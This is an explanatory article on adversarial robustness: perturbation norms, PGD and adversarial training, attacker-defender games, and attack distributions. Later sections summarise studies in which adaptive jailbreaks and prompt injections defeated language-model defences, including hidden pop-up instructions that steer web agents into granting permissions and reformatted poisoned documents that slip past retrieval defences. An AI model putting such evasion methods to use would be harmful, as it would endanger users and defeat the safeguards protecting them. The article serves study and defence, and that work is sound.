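# Attackers who shift their attacks against a fixed model, and how distributional robustness models them

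## Attacks, perturbation budgets and adversarial training

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. In the classic example, an attacker makes an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering its pixels very slightly. Spam filters, malware detectors and chatbots have similar weaknesses. Developers usually train and test a model, then freeze and deploy it, while attackers remain free to change what they send. Distributional robustness concerns how badly such a model could do if its inputs came from a different distribution than its training data, within stated limits. The theory grew out of a simpler setting, in which an attacker may change each input by a small fixed amount.

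### Risk, and the assumption behind it

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, say a picture, and returns a label, say "frog". Its output depends on its parameters θ, which in a neural network are often millions of numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) scores the classifier on an input x whose true label is y: near zero for a good answer, large for a bad one. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. A model that puts 90% on "frog" for a picture of a frog has a loss of about 0.1, and one that puts 1% on it has a loss of about 4.6. The risk is the average loss over a distribution D of inputs and labels:

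risk(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ L(θ, x, y) ]

If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

Developers can't compute the risk exactly because they have only samples from D. They lower the average loss on a training set and then estimate the risk on a separate test set. The estimate is a good guide to later performance only if all the examples in training, testing and use are independent draws from the same distribution. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, blames reliance on it for most of the gap between models' performance on ordinary data and their performance under attack. Someone who supplies the inputs has no reason to draw them independently or from the same distribution, and may well choose them in response to the model.

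### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A claim that a model is "secure" means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists disrupting the service, making the output wrong and extracting private information as the three broad goals of attacks on predictive models. An attacker who wants wrong outputs may accept any error (an untargeted attack) or need a particular one (a targeted attack), such as a face-recognition system mistaking an intruder for a specific employee.

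A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters.

What attackers can do depends partly on when they attack. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data or the model itself, while evasion attacks modify the inputs to a finished model. Evasion attacks are the ones that matter once a model is fixed. An evasion attack produces an adversarial example, an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but changes the model's prediction to a wrong one. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision systems misclassify as speed-limit signs.

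### Measuring the size of a change

"Closely resembles" needs a number. Researchers treat an image as a list of brightness values, write the attacker's change as a second list η, and measure η with a norm, a mathematical notion of length. Three are in common use:

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root.
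- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest single change.

The table shows three possible changes to a greyscale image whose three pixels have brightness 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| New image | Change η | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103, 146, 200 | (3, −4, 0) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 108, 142, 208 | (8, −8, 8) | 24 | 13.9 | 8 |
| 100, 150, 212 | (0, 0, 12) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

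The last change is smaller than the middle one under the L1 and L2 norms but larger under L∞, so the choice of norm determines which counts as a small change.

A perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The standard budget for small colour images is 8/255, or about 0.031. It is a fraction of 255 because software rescales brightness from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, so one step of brightness becomes 1/255. Under L∞, the attacker may change every brightness value in the image at once, each by at most eight steps up or down.

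Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Benchmarks on CIFAR-10 pair the L∞ budget of 8/255 with an L2 budget of 0.5, and each budget allows some perturbations that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing a single number by 0.5, half the brightness range, stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L∞ budget.

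### Projected gradient descent

With whole brightness steps and a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, so no attacker can try all the combinations. But a white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard method for using this gradient. For an L∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

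1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

One round, in symbols, is

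xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π is the projection. Suppose the three-pixel image from before starts at 103, 145, 207, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, and the gradient has signs +, −, +. The step gives 105, 143, 209. The third pixel is now 9 above its original 200, so the projection returns it to 208. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss. The loss itself climbs.) For other norms the permitted region changes shape and the step changes with it. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

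There is no proof that PGD finds the worst allowed change, but Mądry and colleagues argued from experiment that it comes close. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

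Two other common attacks are Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. Carlini–Wagner optimises a different loss from PGD's (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*), so it may find different adversarial examples. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning and finds some perturbations without using gradients.

### Adversarial training

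If PGD can find damaging inputs, a developer can train on them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over parameters of an average of per-input maxima:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + η, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the allowed change to each input that does the most harm. The expectation averages that harm over naturally occurring inputs, and the developer picks the parameters that minimize the average. Because the maximum is inside the average, each input has its own budget, and the attacker cannot change one picture less in order to exceed the budget on another.

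In practice, the developer takes a batch of training images, runs a few steps of PGD on each against the current model, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. The developer then repeats this with the next batch, attacking the updated model. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not quite smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

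For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. The resulting model classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. When the attacker lacked the model and ran seven-step PGD on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%, about 14 points higher than when the attacker ran the same attack on the model itself. The strength of the attack used in training also matters a good deal. Networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets overfitted to that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to PGD.

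### What robust accuracy guarantees

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack or set of attacks. The ideal version, true robust accuracy, covers every change of size up to the budget ε. If a model's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 70% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, there is a 70% chance that the model classifies a random image from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 correctly and that no L∞ change of up to 8/255 would make it wrong.

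This statement is strong but narrow. It covers one family of changes, so it doesn't directly apply to rotating the picture or repainting one corner of it. It also covers only one size of change. When Mądry and colleagues trained a model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded 0.3. Finally, it assumes that the starting pictures arrive naturally. Goodfellow stresses that the measure takes the worst case over the change but only an average over the inputs, so it is not a true worst case if attackers can choose the starting pictures.

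Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that a better attack might find. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack and then records any lower figure that a stronger attack achieves. One entry fell from 75.28% to 73.10% in this way, and another from 71.28% to 64.20%.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented at a 2025 conference, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, the highest figure that no later attack appears to have lowered. This result is missing from the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table, where the top entry has 73.71% after corrections. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models in that table in July 2026, the newest from 2024. For comparison, RobustBench gives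 44.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues and 0.0% for an ordinary model that classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly.

Robust accuracy of about three quarters leaves the problem far from solved, though 100% may be the wrong target. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who built the 73.71% model, predicted in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, based on trends in model and data size. From a small test with people, they estimated that human performance also levels off near 90%, because some attacks within the budget produce images that no longer match their original label. Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel puts the average loss at 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at this budget, relative to ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

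### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face two main kinds of evasion attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it produce harmful content. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants malicious instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it take an unauthorised action or disclose sensitive information.

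Unlike image attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections have no agreed perturbation size. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the difference to what counts as a failure. With images, the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the model answers "dog", the model has made no error. The attack is only interesting if the picture still looks like a cat, and a norm on the perturbation is a rough proxy for that. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces the harmful text, whatever the input, so there need be no innocent original from which to measure a distance. In a prompt injection, the attacker can likewise write almost anything in the material they control, and may spread the instructions over several exchanges.

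Researchers could impose a limit anyway, for instance by allowing only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues see some scientific value in such toy problems, but the field has largely preferred to study attackers without these limits, who are closer to real ones. For language models, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which a given attack causes the intended failure. That rate depends on the judge, often a second language model, and some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless. The rate also covers only the attacks tested, so a low rate doesn't show that the model withstands every change up to some size ε.

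## Why the attacker chooses last when the model is fixed

Attackers often have good reason to move away from the attacks that developers tested a model on. The argument that they will do so has four premises:

1. The model and its defences stay the same while people attack it.
2. Attackers can find out which attacks work, by querying the model, by getting hold of its parameters or by practising on a copy.
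3. Some attacks work better than others.
4. Switching from one attack to another costs little.

If all four conditions hold, the attack mix drifts towards whatever works best. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of inputs under attack A and 60% under attack B. While attackers use A 90% of the time and B 10%, the error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. Once they all use B, it is 0.6, even though the model hasn't changed. The drift ends at the most effective single attack, because the error rate under any mix is a weighted average of the error rates under the separate attacks and can't exceed the highest of them.

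### The spammer and the filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked this out for spam in *Adversarial Classification*. Researchers already had learning methods for data that change over time, but those methods did not allow the change to depend on the classifier, as it does when spammers change their messages to get past a filter.

The filter was naive Bayes, then the standard choice. It scores each word by how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The simulated spammer knew the scores. For each blocked message, it found the cheapest set of changes that would bring the total below the threshold, and made them if they cost less than the message was worth.

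One of the two email collections held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. With a mild penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add words, with each added word reducing the spammer's utility by 1 and each delivered message increasing it by 20.

### Where the premises fail

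Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest over many rounds, with the filter learning afresh after each one. Words that had carried spam past the filter in one round counted against a message in the next, so the spammer dropped them. Out of use, they came to look innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled. Here the model was no longer fixed, and the spammer had no single best attack to drift towards. (Updating a deployed model brings difficulties of its own.)

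The simulated spammer also knew everything about the original filter, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They asked how an attacker could learn enough to evade a classifier, and found efficient ways to reverse-engineer linear classifiers, which include this kind of naive Bayes filter. An attacker's ignorance may therefore be temporary, and it protects the model best when the attacker gets only one try. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. On the attacker's first turn, 0–1% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker could read the earlier replies and continue for up to 15 rounds, 8.3–19.0% succeeded. Some of that gain must come from having more tries, and the two figures don't separate this from the effect of learning from the replies.

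Jain and colleagues also found that a model can be much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 8.3% of the time overall but 60% of the time in one scenario, where attacks on two rival models succeeded only 7% of the time. The samples were small (the 95% interval for the 60% runs from 36% to 80%), but an attacker who noticed the pattern would know which scenario to target. A defence that rules out a whole class of attacks leaves no such weak spot to find. Some AI agents, for example, settle their list of actions before they read any outside text, so nothing in the text can add an action. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) left these "plan-then-execute" designs out of their tests because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, but they note that the designs suit only a limited set of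 tasks.

Switching isn't always easy either. When Dalvi and colleagues allowed the spammer only to replace words with synonyms, to preserve the message's meaning, the filter missed 408 spam messages instead of 481. The filter still did badly, but a higher penalty for altering messages can stop the attacker almost completely. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, varied this penalty in a similar simulation. At the lowest penalty, the sender added about 15 words to each spam message and deleted about 18. When the penalty was 256 times as high, both averages fell below one.

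### The order of moves as a game

Suppose a defender can deploy either of two models, and an attacker can use either of two attacks. The table gives the error rates.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A defender who keeps one model fixed should choose model 2. The attacker will respond with A, and the error rate will be 0.5. No other fixed choice guarantees a lower error rate.

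If the attacker instead commits first, the defender can respond with model 1 against A, for an error rate of 0.1, or model 2 against B, for 0.2. The attacker would pick B, and the defender's error rate would be at most 0.2. Moving first therefore raises the defender's error rate by 0.3. A test with equal shares of the two attacks would not show this difference, because both models would have an error rate of 0.35.

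Write R(m, a) for the error rate of model m under attack a. The example illustrates the minimax inequality:

max over a of [ min over m of R(m, a) ] ≤ min over m of [ max over a of R(m, a) ]

The defender moves last on the left side of the inequality, and the attacker moves last on the right. The inequality always holds because, for any attack a′ and any model m′, the best model against a′ has an error rate of at most R(m′, a′), and the worst attack on m′ produces an error rate of at least R(m′, a′). Since this is true for every choice of a′ and m′, the left side can't exceed the right. Here the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.5.

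A defender who has to move first can still recover part of the difference by choosing at random and keeping the choice secret. Let the defender use model 1 with probability p, drawing anew for every input. The expected error rates are

- under A: 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.4p
- under B: 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

These both equal 0.35 at p = 0.375. The attacker can't do better even by knowing p. The defender can't get below 0.35 either, because an attacker who tosses a fair coin between A and B achieves 0.35 against both models. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain, the order of moves doesn't matter once both sides can randomise in secret.

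The defender must keep every draw secret, though. If the defender draws once and keeps the resulting model deployed, the attacker can discover which model it is and choose accordingly. The average error rate then becomes 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.625 × 0.5, or about 0.54, which is worse than openly deploying model 2.

The order of moves also explains the most encouraging result in the spam experiment. Dalvi and colleagues built a second filter that anticipated the spammer's word-adding strategy, and it missed only 93 of the 481 messages. That result shows what a defender can achieve by moving last, because the spammer had planned against the old filter and had no chance to respond to the new one.

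### Stackelberg games and Kerckhoffs's principle

Economists call a game in which one side commits and the other responds a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower. Brückner and Scheffer cast the learner as the leader. The learner publishes a model with parameters θ, and the follower, who generates the data, then transforms the distribution of inputs. The follower minimises a cost of their own, made up of the loss they suffer from the model's predictions and the price of changing the inputs. The learner's best choice is

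θ* = argmin over θ of [ max over D′ in B(θ) of cost(θ, D′) ]

where B(θ) contains the altered data sets that suit the follower best once θ is known. The maximum is there because the follower may have several equally good responses, and the learner should be ready for the most harmful.

The follower's interests need not be exactly opposed to the learner's. A fraudster, for example, wants to make a profit, not to harm the email provider as much as possible. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a defender who assumes the attacker only wants to cause harm is often too pessimistic. If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed and each input can move only a limited distance, the game has the same structure as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

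In an earlier model, both sides move simultaneously, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by deviating alone. Brückner and Scheffer point out that relying on this equilibrium makes sense only if the attacker has no information about the model before acting. That condition fails when the attacker can probe the filter.

Their experiments support planning for an attacker more clearly than they support any particular order of moves. They trained filters on small samples of the oldest messages in four email collections and tested them on later mail in date order. Across all comparisons, one version of the Stackelberg filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression 57 times and significantly worse 5 times. Compared with the simultaneous-move filter, it did significantly better only 16 times and significantly worse 14 times. In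 a collection that covered about three months, planning for the attacker helped little, probably because the mail had hardly changed. The spammers in these collections were not responding to the filters under test, so the results measure how well each filter performed as spam changed generally over time.

Letting the attacker see the model follows a long practice in cryptography, though it may look harsh. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Under what is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, security should rest only on the key, a small secret that its users can replace. A fixed classifier has no obvious equivalent. Its owner may keep the parameters secret, but replacing them means training another model, and every answer gives an attacker some information about them. In the two-model game, the random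 draw serves as the key. The guarantee of 0.35 still holds even if the attacker knows both models and the probability 0.375.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, reported how much attackers gain by moving last against language models. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. According to Nasr and colleagues, such evaluations usually rely on fixed lists of known attacks, or on generic automated attacks run with little computing power.

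Their own attacks all follow the same loop: propose some inputs, score how the target responds, select the promising ones and use them to improve the next proposals. They ran it in four ways:

- with gradients, as in attacks on images;
- with reinforcement learning, in which a language model that writes attacks learns from its scores;
- with a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts;
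- with human contestants.

They considered white-box attackers, black-box attackers who see the model's output probabilities, and black-box attackers who see only its final output. All the attackers had plenty of computing power. The reinforcement-learning attacker also received the methods section of each defence's paper, and the search attack had access to the confidence score of any detector it targeted. Many real attackers would have less information.

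| Class of defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | 95% or more for all three |
| Training on existing attacks (3) | Trains the model to resist examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Filtering (4) | Has a separate detector screen inputs or outputs | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
| Secret knowledge (2) | Runs a hidden check that attackers supposedly can't anticipate | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

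The defences trained on existing attacks are the most similar to adversarial training. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had an attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, the search succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues see this as a repeat of what happened when image models were trained on weak attacks such as FGSM. Image models became robust only when training searched for strong attacks as it went, and then only to attacks of that kind.

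Attacks on MELON give a rough measure of how much it helps to keep a defense secret. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any action, since repeated actions presumably came from planted instructions. On one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about this mechanism and 95% of the time with complete information. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

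The results also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without any defence, but 47% with a prompting defence called Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures, but didn't test this. PIGuard also made agents much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks with it and 74% without it. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who used that test on that model would have measured a 0% attack success rate even for a defence that did nothing.

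The human contest had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attacked 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

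Most human attempts failed. In 18 of the 30 pairings of a defence with a model that Nasr and colleagues list, fewer than 5% of submissions succeeded. But a single success can be enough against a fixed model, since the attacker can often repeat it. An average over attackers would hide this and make these defences look good.

Nasr and colleagues caution that their success rates aren't comparable between defences, because they tested each defence with the procedure from its original paper. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated graders can be fooled. They also note that their automated attacks are less reliable than PGD is on images, so a defence could survive them and still be weak.

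### Agents that use websites

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. In the tests, the attacker controls a harmless-looking pop-up. The attack succeeds if, before any defence intervenes, the agent requests a file from the attacker, types something into the attacker's sign-in page or grants the attacker a permission.

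The fixed attack used standard pop-ups written without knowledge of the defence. For the adaptive attack, a language model had information about how each defence worked but no access to its parameters. It could change the pop-up's wording and a few background settings, and had at most ten tries per page. Zhang and colleagues tested "browser-use" agents, which receive a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, and "computer-use" agents, which receive only the screenshot. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model. The table shows attack success rates for four of the defences.

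| Defence | Browser-use: fixed | Browser-use: adaptive | Computer-use: fixed | Computer-use: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (screens screenshots) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-context defence (gives examples of caution) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B (screens whole pages) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

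Across all the defences, adaptation raised the average attack success rate from about 81% to 92% for browser-use agents and from about 78% to 92% for computer-use agents. These averages understate its effect on defences that worked against the fixed attack. Most of the defences barely hindered that attack, which succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence, so adaptation could add little. Against SnapGuard, which had stopped most of the fixed attacks, adaptation raised the success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

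Even the fixed attack was a kind of shift from an older benchmark, whose pop-ups state the malicious request openly. WARD-2B had stopped every attack on that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues' standard pop-ups conceal the request, and without any tuning they defeated the same detector about nine times in ten.

Attackers could also develop their attacks on one model and use them against another. Zhang and colleagues took the pages that had reliably fooled Qwen3-VL-8B and showed them to agents built on two other models, with the same defences and no further changes. The average success rates were between 84% and 95%.

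Finally, retraining WARD-2B on the attack pages gave the defender another turn and reduced the success rate of those attacks to zero. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for computer-use agents and 77% for browser-use agents, up from about 1%.

### How much effort it takes

Tests like these assume an attacker with unlimited time, money and computing power, which few real attackers have. Nasr and colleagues defend this assumption because they set out to learn whether the defences work, not what resources an attacker needs to break them. They accept that a defence may rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone has, and they don't count a defence as secure in that sense if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day.

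In practice the effort was often small. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and the model. Zhang and colleagues allowed ten tries. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) defeated their own three-layer defence with even less effort. The defence is for systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker can plant false documents among the genuine ones. It cut the success rate of a known attack from 79% to 1%, but the rate rose back to 62% when the attacker changed only the documents' formatting.

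That last case also shows that adapting can weaken an attack. Without any defence, the reformatted documents succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the originals. The attacker accepted this loss to get past the first layer, and the trade was worthwhile because the defended system did no better than the undefended one.

The objection is stronger when we ask how much harm a defence prevents in ordinary use. Many attackers are careless or in a hurry, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are useful against them. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, at least 81% of attacks still failed after 15 rounds, which is a real benefit if each round costs the attacker money or risks exposure. How long that benefit lasts depends on whether someone more patient finds an attack that works and shares it.

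## From one perturbation budget to a set of attack distributions

An attacker who acts after the model is fixed can change the size of a perturbation, but they can also switch attacks, search harder or start from different images. A probability distribution over everything the attacker sends covers all of these changes.

### Attack distributions and attack mixes

Suppose the attacker has k attacks, A₁ to Aₖ, and each Aᵢ turns an ordinary input x into an altered input Aᵢ(x). An attack mix gives the attacks shares w₁ to wₖ, which are never negative and add up to one. The attacker produces each input as follows:

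1. Draw an ordinary input x, with its true label y, from the distribution D.
2. Draw an attack, taking Aᵢ with probability wᵢ.
3. Send Aᵢ(x) to the model. The true label is still y.

The attack distribution is the distribution of inputs and labels that results. If Dᵢ is the distribution that comes from always using Aᵢ, the mix produces

D_w = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + wₖDₖ

The set of attacks can include leaving the input unchanged. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of image classifiers, uses five types of perturbation: L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, common corruptions such as blur and snow, and no perturbation.

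Most attacks depend on the model. PGD follows the gradient of a particular network, so retraining the network changes Dᵢ even if the attacker keeps the same mix of attacks. When the model is fixed, only the attacker's choices can change the distribution.

Those choices include how the attacker tunes each attack, which can greatly affect the network's accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits, some unaltered and some altered by PGD, Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the prediction changes. The network was 92.9% accurate against DeepFool at the settings used in training. When they raised DeepFool's L∞ budget from 0.11 to 0.4 and its number of steps from 30 to 50, accuracy fell to 7.1%. They ran Carlini–Wagner without any budget, and a somewhat longer search with slightly bigger steps cut accuracy from 68.8% to 23.2%.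 A developer who knew only the names of the attacks used in training would therefore have known little about how well the network would perform against them.

An attacker can also change the starting inputs. An attacker who begins only with pictures of airplanes, or only with pictures that are difficult for the model, replaces D in step 1. This changes the attack distribution even if the attacks and their shares stay the same.

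### Natural shift and poisoned data

Inputs also change for reasons unrelated to attackers, such as a dirty lens or the arrival of winter. Ibrahim and colleagues draw an analogy between such corruptions and attacks, since both vary in type and strength, but their causes differ. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the inputs would have been different if the developer had deployed another model. An attacker running PGD would have sent different images, while fog would have been just as thick.

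If the weather changes slowly, last week's error rate is a fair guide to next week's. A measurement made under attack can become outdated sooner, because the error rate can jump as soon as someone finds a better attack.

Malware is a mixed case. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector whose owner updates it every month to keep up with new malware. In their 2024 data, 27% to 50% of each month's malware families had been absent the month before. Malware writers presumably make some of these changes to get past detectors in general. Li and colleagues call the changes concept drift and treat them separately from evasion attacks, in which someone alters a program to get it past this particular detector.

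Poisoning changes θ, whereas an attack distribution describes the inputs a model receives after θ is fixed. Attackers can't poison a model once it is frozen, but if it is updated monthly, they get a new chance each month. Li and colleagues excluded poisoning by assuming that attackers could change only the inputs.

### Telling attacks apart by their perturbations

If two attacks produced identical distributions, switching between them would not affect a fixed model's performance. In 2022, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether common attacks produce different distributions by training a classifier to identify which attack had altered a CIFAR-10 image.

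Ibrahim and colleagues trained a classifier to identify an attack from its perturbation alone. They ran nine attacks, some of them the same method at two settings, against a network adversarially trained with L∞ PGD. They then subtracted each original image from its altered version to isolate the perturbation. The classifier was a vision transformer, a type of neural network, that had already learned to recognise ordinary photographs, and they retrained only its last layer. On perturbations of test images, it identified the right attack 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

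For seven of the nine attacks, the classifier gave the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one. Ibrahim and colleagues explain the two exceptions:

- It confused the weaker Carlini–Wagner attack with the stronger version and with AutoAttack. The software for the weaker attack often gave up early and left the image almost unchanged, so the classifier had little to go on. The problem disappeared with the stronger settings.
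- It took the stronger DeepFool attack for L∞ PGD. Both had a budget of 8/255, and the target network was about equally accurate under each (46.3% and 47.3%). A separate classifier that had to choose only between these two gave the right one an average probability of 63%, so their distributions overlap but are not the same.

The test was easier than a defender's job, because a defender rarely has the original image to subtract. It also used only airplane images and one target network. But Ibrahim and colleagues made little effort to improve the classifier, and a different approach did much better on a different set of attacks. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) reports 85.05% accuracy in identifying both the attack algorithm and its settings, using JPEG compression to extract a fingerprint from each adversarial example.

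Different attack distributions can do similar amounts of damage, as DeepFool and PGD show. It matters more to a defender whether a model that withstands one attack also withstands the next.

### How well robustness transfers

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied this question in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, using 32 attacks on photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. They used five types of attack, each at six or seven budgets. Three types limited the size of the change to the image, measured by the L1, L2 and L∞ norms respectively. The fourth limited how much the attacker could change the numbers that JPEG compression uses to encode a picture. The fifth, elastic deformation, shifted pixels smoothly, like stretching a picture printed on a rubber sheet. They trained networks against each type at a range of budgets, then tested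 every network against every attack.

Training against elastic deformation was the clearest failure. With larger perturbation budgets, it generally raised accuracy under large elastic deformations but lowered it under all the other attacks. Training against L2 attacks worked better. Compared with L∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy under L∞ attacks and higher accuracy under all the others.

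Kang and colleagues chose budgets carefully because a poor choice can make transfer between attacks look better or worse than it is. A network trained on a mild version of one attack may fail against a severe version of another only because the second is stronger. They showed that a deliberately skewed range of budgets made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were. They therefore drew only conclusions that did not depend on how an attack's strength grows with its budget.

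Newer work finds the same lopsided pattern across more attacks. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, considered 21 attacks, most of them "semantic" ones that imitate things like fog, blur or wood grain. They took a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted L∞ attacks, trained it on one attack at a time and measured how its accuracy changed under the others. Training on norm-limited attacks improved accuracy under most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced it under norm-limited ones. Over all the pairs they plotted, the losses outweighed the gains. They trained for only three passes through the data, though, and longer training might have produced a different balance.

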